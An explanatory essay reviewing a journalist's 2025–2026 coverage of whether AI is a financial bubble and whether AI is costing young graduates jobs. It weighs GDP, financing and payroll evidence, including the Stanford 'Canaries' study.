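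Both Brynjolfsson and someone who thought AI was overrated would expect disappointing returns in 2025, so only later productivity figures can separate the two views. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on overall productivity growth still appeared small. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, which fits an early stage of the J-curve. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, believes a small productivity gain has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Brynjolfsson's forecast runs to the end of the decade, so it could still come true.

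Investors could lose their money even if he is right about productivity. Karma's example is the internet, which transformed the economy and produced some of the most profitable companies in history. People who bought overpriced technology shares in early 2000 still lost money.

### An economy that leans on AI

Karma thinks that AI may be holding up nearly the whole American economy, which would make a bubble matter more. Since 2023, seven firms that investors expected to profit from AI had accounted for most of the rise in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In the first half of 2025, companies' spending on AI contributed more to GDP growth than all consumer spending did. Many experts also thought this spending was a major reason the country had avoided a recession despite tariffs and mass deportations.

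Furman's estimate from November 2026 is much smaller. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to simulate what would have happened without the construction of data centers, and found that the construction alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Most of the equipment comes from abroad, and imports don't add to American GDP. Karma's comparison with consumer spending probably counted the investment without subtracting the imports. The economy was also near full employment, so part of the extra demand raised interest rates, which held back housing and other investment.

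In Furman's simulation, share prices mattered more than the construction. When he added the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, the effect on GDP rose to about 0.6 percent, and unemployment was about 0.3 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. He warns that this is one model, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was holding up nearly the whole economy. They fit better with the other half of Karma's argument, that much of the danger lies in share prices.

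Those prices depended on revenue that had yet to arrive. Karma cites an estimate that by the end of 2025, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Tesla would have spent $560 billion on AI infrastructure in two years and earned $35 billion from AI. The comparison is a little unfair, because a data center can bring in money for years after a company pays for it, though its chips age quickly. OpenAI expected about $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and was valued at roughly $300 billion. Anthropic expected $2 billion to $4 billion and was valued at $183 billion. Both companies were growing fast but were not close to making a profit.

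By mid-2026, Carollo and colleagues write, companies that produce AI models had grown so quickly that they made up a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. But spending grew too. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) calculates that capital spending at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle more than quadrupled in five years, from a combined $97 billion or so in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. It was projected to pass $800 billion in 2026, compared with Karma's figure of $560 billion over two years, and to exceed the companies' operating cash flow for the first time.

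### How a crash could spread

From March 2000 to October 2002, the S&P 500 lost nearly half its value as investors gave up on internet companies. Karma points out that this crash did not cause a wider crisis, and argues that an AI crash might. As a share of the economy, AI investment had already passed the peak of telecom investment in the dot-com years. If that investment stopped, companies would spend less and hire fewer people, and the country could fall into recession.

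In Furman's model, the end of the boom would roughly reverse its effects, but faster than they had built up. Losing 0.6 percent of GDP would hurt, but it would not necessarily mean a recession unless share prices fell well below their level before the boom or something else went wrong at the same time.

Karma briefly mentions a worse possibility that the economist Noah Smith has raised. Much of the industry's expansion relied on private credit, meaning loans from investment funds that face less regulation than banks. Smith argues that if many of those loans failed at once, they could cause a financial crisis. The damage would then depend on who had lent the money and whether they could bear the loss.

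This part of the article has become more relevant. When a technology company builds from its own profits and the project fails, its shareholders take most of the loss. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how companies, as their spending outgrows their cash, rely more on leases, joint ventures, private credit and companies set up to own a single project. Lenders bundle some of the debt into securities for other investors. He warns that these structures increase borrowing against individual data centers and obscure who would owe what if a project failed. Many also depend on a single tenant. He expects the construction to average about 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would make it larger, relative to the economy, than the American canal, railroad or highway booms. This doesn't prove that a crash is coming, but a crash now would probably affect more lenders than one in 2025 would have.

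### What a bubble would mean for jobs

Karma writes that if AI is in a bubble, the good news is that fears of sudden mass job loss are overblown. He cites the economists Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, who used five measures of AI exposure, each an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or help with. They found almost no effect on a range of labor-market indicators. Unemployment had risen three times as fast among the least exposed workers, such as construction workers and fitness trainers, as among the most exposed, such as telemarketers and software developers.

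That comparison counts against the idea that AI was already putting large numbers of workers exposed to it out of work, but it doesn't show that AI protected anyone, since construction has ups and downs of its own. Karma notes that most other studies agreed. In 2026, Carollo and colleagues likewise described the effects on the labor market as small and somewhat mixed, though Karma later wrote about the particular troubles of young graduates.

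A bubble is weaker evidence that jobs are safe than Karma suggests. In a bubble, investors pay too much for the profits they will get. AI companies could replace many workers and still earn little, if competition forced them to sell their services cheaply. A crash would also put people out of work, as Karma had just explained.

He then raises what he calls a "weirder, in-between possibility", based on an interview with Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist. Acemoglu had repeatedly heard from companies that bosses were telling managers to use AI for a fixed share of their work to satisfy the board. Karma reasons that such companies might lay people off or hire fewer because they believe AI has made their other workers more productive, even when it hasn't. Unemployment would then rise with no gain in output.

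Karma offers the office computer as a precedent. In *A World Without Email* (2021), the computer scientist Cal Newport describes how companies from the 1980s on dismissed secretaries and typists because computers let professionals write their own letters and schedule their own meetings. Those professionals then spent so much time on clerical work that companies had to hire more professionals. A later study of 20 large companies found that those with this kind of imbalance were spending 15 percent more on salaries than they needed to.

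Karma admits that the scenario sounds unlikely, and he names no company that has made this mistake with AI. His best evidence is the METR trial. If experienced programmers could take longer to finish their own tasks and still believe they had been faster, an executive several levels above them would have little chance of noticing the slowdown.

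## AI and the job market for young graduates in his 2026 coverage

Seven months after the bubble article, Karma wrote about recent college graduates, the workers who seemed most likely to lose out to AI first, in *Young People Are Falling Behind, but Not Because of AI*. The Atlantic published it in early April 2026, and the same text also circulates as *The job market for young people is brutal. Is AI to blame?* Karma calls the idea that AI is already taking graduates' jobs "wrong—or at least premature". Two months earlier, the magazine had run Josh Tyrangiel's *America Isn't Ready for What AI Will Do to Jobs* (2026), which has a more worried headline.

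Karma also discussed the subject on *Plain English*, the podcast hosted by Derek Thompson, who wrote "Work in Progress" before him. Thompson (2026) introduced the episode, *The Job Market for Young People Is Brutal*, by admitting that he had at first blamed AI and that others had since changed his mind three times.

### A misleading unemployment rate

College graduates in their 20s used to have lower unemployment than other workers. By April 2026, Karma told Thompson, the rate for graduates aged 22 to 27 was close to 6 percent, compared with about 4 percent for the whole workforce. The graduates' rate had also risen nearly twice as fast as the overall rate since 2022. AI is best suited to white-collar work, so this pattern is consistent with AI replacing entry-level workers.

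Karma calls the comparison a "statistical mirage". The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks. Suppose 100 people without degrees want jobs and ten of them don't have one, an unemployment rate of 10 percent. If four of the ten stop looking, the rate drops to about 6 percent, though nobody has found work. The economists Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag found that many young people without degrees had stopped looking, which made graduates look uniquely unlucky. When they measured employment among everyone aged 25 and under except full-time students, they found that it had fallen further since 2023 for people without degrees than for graduates. Goldschlag told Karma that the finding made him doubt "that this is an AI story".

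The correction is convincing, but it rules out less than Karma suggests, because the two groups do different work. According to *Class of 2026*, an analysis by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, 18.5 percent of young graduates work in professional and business services, compared with 8.1 percent of young people without degrees, who more often work in shops, transportation, construction and factories. Tariffs could therefore be hurting young people without degrees while AI hurts graduates.

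Karma also points out that graduates' advantage peaked during the Great Recession and has shrunk steadily since. The proportion of young adults with a bachelor's degree has grown by roughly a third since 2008, mostly because less selective universities enrolled more students. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, told Karma that more graduates therefore compete for jobs and that the average graduate is less skilled. The share of online job postings asking for a degree has also fallen since 2010, according to research from the San Francisco Federal Reserve. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, dates the divergence between young graduates' unemployment and everyone else's to about April 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT therefore can't have started the divergence, though AI could have made it worse later.

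Karma is most persuaded by evidence that the workers most exposed to AI aren't doing worst. He cites results from Eckhardt and Goldschlag that he had also used in September. He adds a finding by Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist of the payments company Stripe, that since June 2023 unemployment among young workers had risen most in the least exposed occupations. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab and co-wrote a similar analysis, told him she was open to the idea that AI could displace beginners but did not see it "anywhere in the data".

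Karma writes that AI might even be creating jobs for graduates. In a New York Federal Reserve survey, firms that said AI had led them to hire more people outnumbered those that said it had led them to hire fewer. Companies employed more software developers than ever, and Tedeschi said that AI had sped up hiring at Stripe. But Stripe is only one company, and the total number of developers can rise even if companies hire fewer beginners.

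### The big freeze

Karma's own explanation is what he calls "the big freeze", a job market in which few people lose their jobs and few find new ones. More than a year earlier, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *The Job Market Is Frozen* (2025), he had written that hiring had slowed to a pace last seen shortly after the Great Recession, when unemployment was nearly twice as high. The share of workers quitting to find new jobs had fallen by a third from its peak. By April 2026, he told Thompson, the hiring rate was the lowest since 2010, when about 10 percent of the workforce was unemployed.

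A job-market freeze hurts young people most because they don't have jobs yet. When someone leaves for a better job, a colleague moves up to fill the gap, and eventually a position opens at the bottom for a graduate. If nobody leaves, that position never opens. Thompson compared this to a full hotel, which is comfortable for the guests but useless to anyone who arrives without a room. *Countries for Old Men*, a study of the pay gap between older and younger workers in rich countries, describes a slower version of the same problem. Companies can't easily add senior positions or change older employees' contracts, so when there are more older workers and growth is weak, younger workers have less chance of a well-paid role. The study is more about careers than first jobs, but it shows how young workers can fall behind without any new technology.

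The freeze began in mid-2022. At first, Karma writes, employers who had lost staff to frantic job-switching during the pandemic held on to the workers they had. As the freeze went on, he came to think that uncertainty was also responsible. Companies feared a recession and did not know who would win the 2024 election, so they put off opening new locations and launching new products. After the election they faced changing tariffs, attacks on the Federal Reserve and the statistical agencies, higher-than-expected inflation, and a foreign conflict that threatened the oil market. Deming told him that a young employee is an investment that takes time to pay off, so young people are the first workers companies stop hiring when they can't predict the future.

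Karma attributes almost none of the problem to what AI can already do. In one parenthetical sentence, he mentions that employers may be waiting to see what AI will do. Several economists told him this could be part of the wider uncertainty but was hard to see in the data. He does not discuss interest rates as a cause, and he says that companies kept their workers after the pandemic, not that they had hired too many.

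These causes are hard to separate. An employer who postpones hiring because of tariffs and one who postpones it because AI may soon do the work both end up with one fewer entry-level worker and no layoffs. Measures of AI exposure don't help much, because they estimate what AI could do in an occupation, not what a particular manager expects from it.

Other reporting supports the claim of a freeze. Ember (2026), writing in The New York Times in March, called the lack of hiring and firing the main obstacle for young job seekers and described college career offices telling one another that fewer employers were registering for their spring job fairs. EPI also considers the low hiring rate a major cause of graduates' difficulties. The evidence that uncertainty caused the freeze is weaker. Karma relies on an index of policy uncertainty, which had reached its highest sustained level, and on what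 employers told him and Guy Berger, a labor economist at the Burning Glass Institute. Employers have something to worry about almost every year, so this explanation is hard to disprove. Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* reports that hiring in May 2026 was far stronger than expected, although an early start to the summer season may explain that. The institute agrees with Karma that a degree protects young workers less than it used to.

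### Why people with jobs are unhappy too

According to its description, the *Plain English* episode covers why the public's mood about the economy matters even when official statistics look better. The freeze is one reason. Karma told Thompson that workers have usually got raises by changing jobs, so people who dislike their work or want more money are also stuck. He cited a finding from Glassdoor, a website where employees review their companies, that more than two-thirds of workers felt trapped in their roles.

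A survey about feeling stuck is subjective evidence, but the fall in quitting that Karma had reported in 2025 supports it. Someone who can't leave a bad job still counts as employed, so the unemployment rate doesn't capture the problem. In his 2024 article on the vibecession, Karma had attributed the public's gloom mainly to prices and politics. The freeze makes more of that gloom look like a reasonable response to the job market.

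### The Stanford payroll study

The best evidence against Karma's account comes from a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford. Brynjolfsson had given Karma the J-curve argument in 2025. Karma's April article does not mention the study, though its first version had come out the previous August. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the study with data through June 2026.

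The researchers use records from ADP, which handles payroll for other firms. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 and covers 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, then compare how employment has changed in each group since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The paper, like the studies Karma cited, finds no general loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older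 workers.

Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a study that combines all ages could easily miss this. Tedeschi's result is harder to reconcile with it, because he looked at young workers too. One possible explanation is that unemployment figures by occupation are generally based on a person's last job. A graduate who has never had a job would not appear under any occupation, but the payroll records would show that a company had hired fewer beginners.

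The study also has serious weaknesses, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the results as early warnings, not estimates of what AI caused. In one set of tests, they use data from firms they can track from 2018 onward to compare the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for other explanations.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Standard error |
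|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Whether the job can be done remotely | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Actual working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, degrees and working from home | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, so Karma probably lost little by leaving them out. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and after all three adjustments, what remains could be due to chance. That fits Deming's view that there are too many graduates, which would weaken job prospects in every occupation that employs many of them, whether or not AI can do the work. But AI may be best at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. If so, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The researchers also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which a surplus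 of graduates doesn't readily explain.

There are other reasons for caution. The gap between more and less exposed occupations had already widened during the pandemic, although by November 2022 it was roughly back to its earlier size. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its model Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of that kind of use, and that this effect shrinks with age. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI as a helper. This pattern is harder to explain without AI, because a general fear of tariffs or recession would not obviously produce it.

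The study supports Karma on the freeze. Since 2022, hiring and departures have both fallen at every age and every level of exposure. The gap for young workers in exposed occupations opened because companies hired fewer of them, not because they left or lost their jobs at a growing rate. The researchers conclude that firms cut this hiring by more than a freeze would explain, even though a freeze could hit these occupations harder because people who go to college start work later and depend more on new openings. They also cite a study from California that found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees, so the damage may not be limited to hiring.

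The freeze is probably a large part of why young people in general are struggling, and AI is probably part of why those in exposed occupations are struggling more. Karma was right that the unemployment rate is poor evidence against AI. His statement that "almost every data point available" points away from AI was too strong even in April, and the gap has since widened. Other analysts remain divided. EPI notes that employment has grown in occupations young graduates tend to fill, while *Is AI putting graduates out of work already?* (2026), published in May, concludes from its own analysis that AI may be harming some graduates' prospects.

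### What changed from September 2025

Karma's conclusion about jobs barely changed between the two articles. In September 2025 he thought fears of sudden mass job loss were overblown if AI was in a bubble, and in April 2026 he still saw no sign that AI was keeping young people out of work. He also relied on some of the same evidence in both, and the Eckhardt and Goldschlag data ended in 2025.

His reasons had changed more. In the earlier article, he argued that AI was too unreliable to save companies much work. In the later one, he hardly discusses how good AI is and relies on employment data instead. Karma acknowledges that AI companies had recently released agents that could do many of the tasks companies give to beginners, and he does not find it comforting that the job market for young people was weak before those agents arrived. He also drops his earlier suggestion that bosses might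 cut jobs because they wrongly believed AI had made their other workers more productive.

Karma ends by arguing that if experts can't explain the job market now, people should be wary of confident, frightening predictions about AI. Some economists have been more willing to make predictions. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) interviewed three of them in August, including Brynjolfsson and Anders Humlum, who differed on how much AI was affecting the job market. All three had signed an open letter the month before, warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and might displace workers on a large scale. It is unclear whether Karma has revised his view since the new Stanford figures came out.
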